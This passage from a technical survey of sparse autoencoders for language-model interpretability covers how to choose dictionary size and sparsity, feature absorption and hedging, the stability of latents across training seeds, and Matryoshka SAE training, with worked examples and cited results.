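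A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin also trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features to check whether better dictionaries get better scores. Sparse probing mostly passed this check. Spurious correlation removal, which deletes latents to make a biased classifier less biased, failed badly and ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Luo and colleagues found that this second score rises with dictionary size, while Karvonen and colleagues found that it falls for most designs, but neither trend should have much influence on the choice of size. Chanin could not run the same check on RAVEL because it needs real cities and languages. The RAVEL result is therefore reliable as a measurement, but less certain as evidence that the larger dictionary has better latents.

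The other trends have broader support. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As size grew, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design. It got only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail together. Every SAE received the same amount of training data, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained. The most suitable size may also depend on the model. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, the scores that depend on labelled concepts followed different patterns, perhaps because the model represents professions and spelling less well.

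SAEBench also advises against merging its scores into one number, since the weights would be arbitrary. Users therefore still have to choose a purpose, and some purposes have poor tests. To test knowledge removal, SAEBench finds latents that fire more on biology texts than on ordinary ones, sets them to negative values whenever they fire, and measures how much knowledge the model loses about biology and about everything else. Gemma 2 2B scored well enough on only one of the existing question sets for this test to be meaningful.

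No test in the suite traces a mechanism. The nearest is the loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5, the score is 0.95. Tracing a mechanism requires a high score, because a mechanism missing from the reconstruction can't be traced, but a high score doesn't show that the latents divide the mechanism sensibly.

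Sometimes a method that doesn't use a dictionary works better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. Chanin cites work in which logistic regression detected labelled properties better than SAE latents did, and prompting steered models better. If good labels are available, it makes sense to include a linear probe in the comparison before spending time on dictionary sizes.

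### Counting bits

A survey has no single task on which to score a dictionary, so researchers have looked for general criteria. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to another person. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits. This is the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor.

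The cost per input is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the dictionary size, $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to name one latent, and $B$ is the number of bits for its activation value. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each one costs more to name. The total should therefore be lowest somewhere in between.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006, because the 7 bits should be added to the number of bits needed to identify the entry, not multiplied by it. The SAE's description is still the shortest,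 though by a much smaller margin, and the comparison favors the SAE because it is allowed some error while the other two are exact.

The main experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, small ones with many active latents learned dots and fragments, while large ones with few active latents learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes, which several digits can share. This is the result one would hope for, but digits are an easy case because strokes are obviously sensible parts.

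Minimising description length and maximising sparsity can also lead to different choices about feature composition. Suppose two features are each on for 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.20 and a description length of 0.938 bits per input. A dictionary with latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" has a lower L0, 0.19, but a longer description length, 0.954 bits. If the two features are instead on together for 8% of inputs, the three-latent dictionary has both the lower L0 and the shorter description length, 0.685 bits. Minimising description length therefore merges features that usually occur together and tends to keep unrelated ones separate, whereas maximising sparsity always favours merging.

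These results depend on how the sender encodes the list of active latents. In the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, the large dictionary has 100 latents, one for each combination, and the small one has 20, one for each colour and each shape. If the combinations are equally common and every feature is always at full strength, activation values need no bits. The large dictionary has 80 more vectors, each with 768 numbers of 8 bits, so it needs an extra 491,520 bits of one-time storage.

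| How the sender names the active latents | 100 latents, 1 active | 20 latents, 2 active | Inputs before the large dictionary pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent separately | 6.64 bits | 8.64 bits | 245,760 |
| As one unordered pair out of 20 | 6.64 bits | 7.57 bits | about 531,000 |
| One colour and one shape | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | never |

The formula above assumes that the sender names each latent separately. SAE training sets are much larger than either break-even point (Luo and colleagues used 100 million activations), so the first two codes would favour "blue square" latents even though colour and shape are independent. The third code removes this advantage, but to use it the sender must already know that the latents fall into two groups, which is the kind of structure the researcher was hoping to discover. Choosing a grain by description length still requires assumptions,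 though it makes them explicit.

It is also awkward for setting sparsity alone. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that the comparison requires dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error. If the dictionary size is fixed, changing L0 changes the error, so dictionaries with different L0 can't be compared this way.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a low L0 corrupts the SAE latents themselves. Most papers on SAEs instead treat L0 as a trade-off between fewer active latents and better reconstruction, with no setting that is simply wrong.

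One experiment used artificial data with five features, of which two are active in an average input. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. If one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each absorbed some of its direction, and if it tended not to occur with them, they absorbed a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

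Training mixes correlated features because doing so reduces the error. When too few latents can be active, a latent that also covers part of a correlated feature makes up for one that has to stay off. In a larger test with 50 features and 11 on at a time, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher choosing between them on the usual plot of error against sparsity would therefore reject the dictionary with the correct directions.

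Setting L0 too high mixes features too, but many latents stay correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. A high L0 is also easier to recover from. SAEs that started with a high L0 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up did not fully recover.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values of L0 and computing the average similarity, ignoring sign, between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises the average. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the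 four from Luo and colleagues, and the trends with size in those four may differ at a higher L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others were more mixed, so there may be no L0 that suits every latent.

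Hierarchies complicate the argument for a correct L0, which assumes that each input activates a definite number of features. A comma activates two features if the model represents both "comma" and "punctuation", but only one if "punctuation" is just the interpreter's summary of several finer features. The correct L0 therefore depends on how many levels the model has, which is still disputed. Tight sparsity does seem to hide parent features, as it did for Peng and colleagues.

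The best L0 also depends on the purpose. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often makes latents easier for people to understand, while a high L0 improves RAVEL scores and reduces absorption. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests. Those include the tests Chanin later found unreliable, so for detection a better starting point is an L0 of about 200, which comes from a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks. Researchers who compare dictionary sizes should score at least two or three values of L0 at each size, or they may mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of size.

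### Training the same dictionary twice

SAEs start from random weights, so a latent that appears at one dictionary size may be a result of those weights and not of the size. Checking whether another dictionary of the same size also has the latent helps tell the two apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared. They conclude that the latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

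The 30% is far below the 94% that Leask and colleagues found with smaller SAEs. But the two studies used different models, and Paulo and Belrose studied a different part of the network, so we can't conclude from this gap that larger dictionaries are less stable. A fair comparison would vary only dictionary size.

In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent with a similar direction, and as unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and roughly 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

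The unstable latents contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable latents and, because unstable latents fire less often, sets of unstable ones four times as large. Deleting the stable ones still did far more damage to both. The unstable latents also tend to respond to the text's surface form. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mention phrases and grammatical roles.

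The unstable latents point in different directions in different runs but cover nearly the same region of activation space, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 came back in almost every run, while a latent for one of the 20 came back in only about a quarter of them. For latents like these, an interpreter can defend a claim about the group but not about any one member, which is a reason to choose a coarser description regardless of dictionary size.

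Measuring stability also reveals a failure that automated interpretability misses. On a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, descriptions could still score highly at predicting the latents, but few of the latents recurred in another run.

However, choosing L0 by stability would favor lower values, contrary to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the unstable share grew from 5% to 12% and the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. One explanation is that a low L0 makes every run learn the same mixtures of features. Correlations in the data determine which features get mixed, and these correlations don't change with the seed, so a latent can be reproducible and still wrong. Stability is therefore a poor reason to choose a lower L0, though it still makes sense to distrust a latent that doesn't recur across seeds.

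It helps to train a few seeds at each dictionary size and check that the differences between sizes are larger than the differences between seeds. The extra runs can also be put to use. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible, and trained briefly starting from those. The result explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

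### Tokens, passages and brains

These dictionaries all describe one token at a time, which also affects how fine-grained their features are. A token-level SAE has to reconstruct information about each token's spelling, punctuation and position, as well as the subject of the passage. A researcher interested in the subject may do better by using longer units of text than by changing the dictionary size.

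In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base, averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a passage's own average, and their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document. Every dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 128 active on average.

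In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk SAE's latents tracked a stable concept that no surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE. The clearest difference was in detecting backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. When Wang and colleagues rewrote such texts to remove giveaway words like "wait", a Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of them, while the latents from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. A token-level SAE did best on the original texts, which still contained those words.

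The best passage-level SAE also depended on the task. Mean-Chunk was better for steering, while Cross-Chunk was better at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

Part of this may come from sparsity. For a passage of 512 tokens, a passage-level SAE has about 128 active latents in total, while a token-level SAE has about 128 for each token. So few latents leave little room for spelling, even without the effect of averaging. Averaging also discards information about where in the passage a feature occurred, so these SAEs are no use for studying how the model handles a particular comma.

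In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) compared levels of detail within a single dictionary for an unusual purpose, predicting brain activity. The dictionary was a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents ordered from general to specific. They used its latents to predict activity in the brains of eight people who listened to 200 sentences in a scanner. In the brain's language areas, the latents predicted responses about as well as the model's full activations.

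The predictions relied mostly on the first 128 latents, which are the most general and make up 0.4% of the dictionary. These include latents for people, scenery and emotional talk. Lepori and colleagues checked that this wasn't just because the specific latents were inactive on their sentences. They suggest that the brain's language areas and the language model are partly organised in the same way at this general level. But each point in the scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which may favour general latents. Recordings from single neurons could favour more specific ones, even with the same sentences and dictionary.

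## Checking a general feature for missing cases

A latent that seems to represent a general property can fail to activate on some inputs that have it. These gaps are easy to overlook because people usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and those texts don't include any on which it wrongly fails to activate. To find the gaps, a researcher has to start from inputs that definitely have the property and check whether the latent activates on them.

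### The latent that skips "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran this check on the first letter of a word, a property with a clear right answer. They found feature absorption, in which specific latents take over some of a general latent's cases. A language model receives a common word as a single token, so it can't read the letters directly from its input, but Gemma 2 2B still names the first letter correctly most of the time.

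Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word, whose first letter the model must give. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. They trained one linear probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

The linear probe is a fair standard because it separates cases with a flat boundary in activation space, and a latent in a ReLU SAE also fires on one side of such a boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that some properties have no such boundary, because the cases with the property surround or overlap the cases without it. If the probe succeeds, a good boundary exists, and a latent that misses many cases has learned a different one.

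In one SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires), is 0.81. But it does not fire on the word "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

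Chanin and colleagues also tested whether this affects the model's answer. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. The effect was above 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent. After they removed the S component from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So in this dictionary, the "short" latent carries the information that "short" starts with S, and the apparently general S latent plays no part.

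### Why sparsity produces gaps

Suppose a parent feature applies to 10% of inputs and one of its children applies to 2%. If each latent fires whenever its feature is present, the two add $0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12$ to the average number of active latents per input. Now suppose the child's decoder direction also carries the parent's content, and the parent latent doesn't fire when the child latent does. The parent latent then fires on 8% of inputs and the child latent on 2%, which adds only 0.10. The reconstruction is equally good, but the parent latent now detects only 80% of the inputs where the parent feature applies.

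The parent latent misses more cases with each child that gets its own latent. If a larger dictionary adds latents for four more children, each covering a separate 1% of inputs, and these also fire in place of the parent, the parent latent detects only 40% of its cases. The total sparsity penalty is still 0.10, compared with 0.16 if the parent fired every time.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the child takes over gradually. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions of the parent and child features, with length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder directions are

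$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

and the decoder directions are

$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

When only the parent is present, the activation vector is $f_1$. The parent latent's activation is 1, the child latent's is 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. When both are present, the activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$. The child latent's activation is 1, and the parent latent's is

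$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$$

The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

It is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes one value from another. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

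In the example above, this is $0.12 - 0.02\delta$. The number of active latents drops only at $\delta = 1$, when the parent latent turns off completely, but the sum of activations falls steadily as $\delta$ rises to 1. Training can therefore reach full absorption through small steps that each reduce the loss.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer as $\delta$ rises without increasing the penalty. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, so the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. When both features are present, the two activations then sum to $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the incentive is weaker but remains. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form and doesn't show that training will find them.

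Small experiments suggest that training an SAE on hierarchical features can lead to absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent latent turned off whenever the child was present, and the child latent represented both. The SAE still recovered the other two features. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired weakly when both were present instead of turning off. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty and instead limits how many latents can fire on average, also absorbed the parent. Turning off the parent latent leaves room under the limit for another latent to fire, which improves the reconstruction.

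### Measuring how often it happens

A latent can miss cases without any absorption. For example, one SAE has one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each misses about half of what a researcher might call "starts with L", but the division is easy to see and may be useful. Chanin and colleagues therefore treat latents for the same letter as one detector. They train a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and add a latent to the detector whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

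They then collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of these main latents fires. For each word, they estimate the effect of zeroing every active latent, using an approximation that is faster than removing them one by one. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

- its similarity to the letter's probe is above 0.025;
- its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

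The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that a wide range of values would work as well.

They ran the test on hundreds of public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using both the original ReLU design and TopK. Every SAE they tested showed absorption. They plot the rates by layer, L0 and letter but don't give an overall figure. The rates are higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern across layers. The most affected letters vary widely from one SAE to another, so a good result for one letter is weak evidence about the next.

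No SAE latent matched the probes at detecting first letters. At a low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. At a high L0, they caught most cases but also fired on many wrong words. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Detection of rare letters such as Z was best at the lowest L0 available. These values are well below the L0 of about 200 that suits a wider range of probing tasks, so a single property is a poor basis for setting sparsity.

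The gaps also affect attempts to change the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's true first letter and turned on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs, for layers 7 to 9, this changed the model's answer substantially on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

The measured rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases in which several latents jointly encode the letter or the main latent fires weakly. The test also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

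Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure to remove these limits. On each word where the main latents account for less of the probe's direction than the model's activations contain, they compute

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

where $M$ is the amount of that direction supplied by the main latents and $A$ is the amount supplied by others. If these are 3 and 1, the score for that word is 0.25. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly, with zero for words where nothing is missing. This works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it no longer tests whether the absorbing latents affect the model's answer. With the published settings, any other latent that points even slightly towards the probe contributes to $A$, so some of the score may be incidental overlap. The two measures can give quite different numbers for the same SAE and should not be compared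 directly.

Luo and colleagues used the revised measure when they found that absorption rises with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

Spelling is an unusual property because every common word could have its own latent, and the first letter is a parent to all of them. Absorption could therefore be peculiar to this test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the test to families of related concepts in GPT-2 and found absorption there as well. The theory also isn't specific to spelling, since it requires only a parent, a child and pressure for sparsity.

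### The opposite error in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary with no latents for the children can't lose cases to them, but it produces a different error, called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent for that feature also picks up part of the other.

Take the same parent and child, on 10% and 2% of inputs, but allow only one latent, which reads and writes along a single direction of length 1:

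$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

At $\theta = 0$, the latent represents the parent and nothing else. The expected squared error is

$$0.08\sin^2\theta + 0.02(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is 0.020 for the pure parent and falls to a minimum of about 0.015 at an angle of 13 degrees. The best latent by this standard is 0.97 parts parent and 0.23 parts child. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a single latent on features with the same ratio of frequencies, its child component was also about a quarter as large as its parent component. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one.

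Hedging can also occur between correlated features that aren't hierarchical. If two features are negatively correlated, a latent for one can include a negative component of the other, as can happen when L0 is too low. The latent did not mix in the other feature when the two were independent, or when they were weakly positively correlated and the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Adding a second latent removed the hedging for features that were merely correlated, but for a parent and child it led to absorption instead.

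| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| Part of the training objective responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| Effect on the parent latent | Silent on some of its cases | Contains part of another feature |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different | The same |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Hierarchy or any other correlation |
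| Gets worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE trained on the same data without the new latents, and subtracted the movement expected by chance.

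In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a single added latent fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most was for "rel", an HTML attribute those links use. A stylesheet is only one of the things "rel" can link to, so the old latent had apparently mixed a parent with one of its children.

Across dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. A very low L0 also made hedging worse in some SAEs, but dictionary size had a much larger effect. The 2,048-latent dictionary with the best absorption score in Luo and colleagues' comparison is therefore in the range where hedging is most severe. A recall test wouldn't detect hedging, since the mixed latent still fires whenever its parent feature is present. But steering the model with that latent adds part of a correlated feature, such as one of the parent's children,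 along with the intended one.

"Absorption" also has another meaning in this literature, closer to hedging. Zhang uses it for a whole family of children collapsing into one shared parent direction. Suppose $k$ children are active together, each with a distinctive component of size $\alpha$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error, while a single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

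$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two active children the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and for four it is about $1.33\alpha^2$. With only one child active, the parent never gives a lower loss. A token can't be both a comma and a semicolon, so this calculation gives no reason for "punctuation" to replace its children in a dictionary with room for them all. The formula agreed with direct comparisons of the two losses in all 30 settings that Zhang simulated, and trained SAEs came close to it in 12 of 16.

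Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so one can offset the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making small groups of latents reconstruct the input on their own, but each group then hedges as a small dictionary would. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave these inner groups less weight in the loss. On artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 almost cancelled both errors. When the children's frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all three.

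They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested groups. The best compromise gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest group, with 128 latents, had about a third of the full weight. Over ten training runs, SAEs with this weighting did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts with one latent and at separating concepts from one another, and their absorption score remained good. They don't expect the weighting to remove either error completely.

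Dalili and Mahdavi propose giving each dictionary unit several dimensions instead of one. In Mistral-7B, the months of the year form a ring, and an ordinary SAE covers it with many latents, each representing a small part. One unit of their design represented the whole ring in calendar order. Their design had less absorption than ordinary SAEs on both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but its reconstruction was worse in the GPT-2 comparison.

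### Running the check

None of these remedies guarantees that a particular latent covers all its cases, so anyone who relies on a general latent needs to test it:

1. Collect inputs that have the property and inputs that don't, and set some of each aside for testing.
2. Train a linear probe on the same activations that the SAE receives.
3. Use the training inputs to find the latent that best detects the property, and add others if they clearly improve the result.
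4. On the test inputs, compare the recall of these latents with that of the probe, at similar precision.
5. List the cases that only the probe catches, and look for what they have in common.
6. Find which other latents supply the probe's direction on those cases, then set them to zero and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a "punctuation" latent catches 80% of punctuation marks and the probe catches 98%. If most of the missing cases are semicolons, and a latent for semicolons in computer code supplies the missing direction, absorption is the likely explanation. The researcher can then use the two latents together or use the probe. If the missing cases have nothing in common and no other latent supplies the direction, the latent's threshold may be too high. In a TopK SAE, the latent may also have responded to the input but ranked below the $k$ latents that were allowed to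 fire. This is easy to check from the encoder's scores before the cut.

The latent chosen in step 3 may match the property only by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probing on a few latents stays fairly accurate even when core parts of the SAE are random and untrained, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match any concept by chance. A high score on the test inputs shows that the latent is a usable detector, but not that the SAE learned the property. The same applies to the latents that fire on the missing cases, which is why step 6 includes an intervention.

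The check takes little computing time. For an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues needed 33 minutes to prepare their first-letter test and 26 minutes per SAE to run it for all 26 letters on one consumer graphics card. Getting labels takes more effort. Software can label first letters automatically, but for a property such as deception, people need to collect examples and agree on them. The rarest kinds of case are the most likely to be missing from those examples, and they may be the ones where a specific latent fires instead of the general one.

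The check also requires the researcher to know the property in advance, so it can cover only a small fraction of a dictionary. Artificial data avoid this problem because their features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores the precision and recall of every latent against 16,384 such features, but no equivalent list exists for a real language model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) offer a partial substitute in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give a language model texts that activate a latent, ask it to write similar ones, and count how often the latent fires on the new texts. Many latents that looked easy to interpret did poorly, and human reviewers confirmed that the texts they missed resembled the originals. In all seven kinds of SAE studied, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, as absorption would predict. But the language model is given only texts on which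 the latent already fires, so the test will reveal a gap like "short" only if one of the new texts happens to include it.

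## Training dictionaries that hold several levels

An ordinary sparse autoencoder rarely learns "punctuation" and "comma" as two clean latents. A small dictionary tends to blend them, and in a large one the general latent tends not to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Training a series of dictionaries and choosing among them takes a lot of compute, and a researcher who needs both levels at once still has to match related latents across dictionaries. Several groups have instead changed the training so that one dictionary keeps both general and specific latents.

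### General latents that have to work alone

The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. In their main experiment, these consist of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss adds up their errors:

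$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of five sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. A further term revives latents that have stopped firing. Latents in the first group contribute to all five reconstructions, so training pushes them to represent things that are useful on many inputs, while latents in the last group contribute to only one and can specialise.

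The nesting also penalizes absorption. Suppose the parent feature is present on 10% of inputs and the child on 2%, and the inner dictionary contains the parent latent while only the outer one contains the child latent. If the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, the full dictionary can still reconstruct everything, but the inner one fails to reconstruct two features on those inputs instead of one. Its average squared error rises by 0.02, while the average number of active latents falls by 0.02. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, absorption lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is above 1. In an ordinary SAE, it does so for any $\lambda$ above zero. The same is true here if the parent and child latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one then includes the other.

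Bussmann and colleagues show the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent stopped firing on many instances of "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general latent that still fired on them.

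The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for a BatchTopK SAE. On the first-letter test, its absorption score (lower is better) was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE also did better at separating concepts from one another, but one of the two tests behind that result was spurious correlation removal, which Chanin later found unreliable. The absorption result is more convincing because the gap is large and the nesting gives a clear reason for it.

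There is also some evidence that Matryoshka SAEs show less composition, meaning that their latents share fewer parts. In a further comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest Matryoshka SAE, which had 36,864 latents, and 55% for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size.

Matryoshka SAEs don't help on every model. On a model trained on chess games, where the board state supplies a list of known features, they recovered those features about as well as other designs at a low L0 and slightly worse at a high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a high L0 is large relative to such a small model's capacity, and they give more weight to their results on Gemma.

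A user can also drop the later groups to get a coarser description from the same dictionary. In the 36,864-latent SAE, about 22 of the 32 latents active on a typical input come from the first 2,304. But each truncated dictionary explains less variance than an ordinary SAE of the same size and sparsity, so an ordinary SAE is better for someone who needs only one level and cares mostly about reconstruction.

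The number of groups makes only a modest difference. With three groups instead of five, reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but reconstructions preserved predictions less well and automated interpretability got worse. Choosing the group sizes at random during training gave similar results to fixing them. Weighting each group's error by the number of latents it adds preserved predictions better but increased absorption. With the standard five groups, that scheme gives the smallest group only a seventeenth of the largest group's weight. The best compromise between absorption and hedging that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found gave it about a third.

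Nesting also doesn't make the latents reproducible. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the loss doesn't guarantee the same general latents in another training run or at another sparsity level. Latents in the first group therefore need to be checked across seeds, like any others.

### Nesting sparsity instead of size

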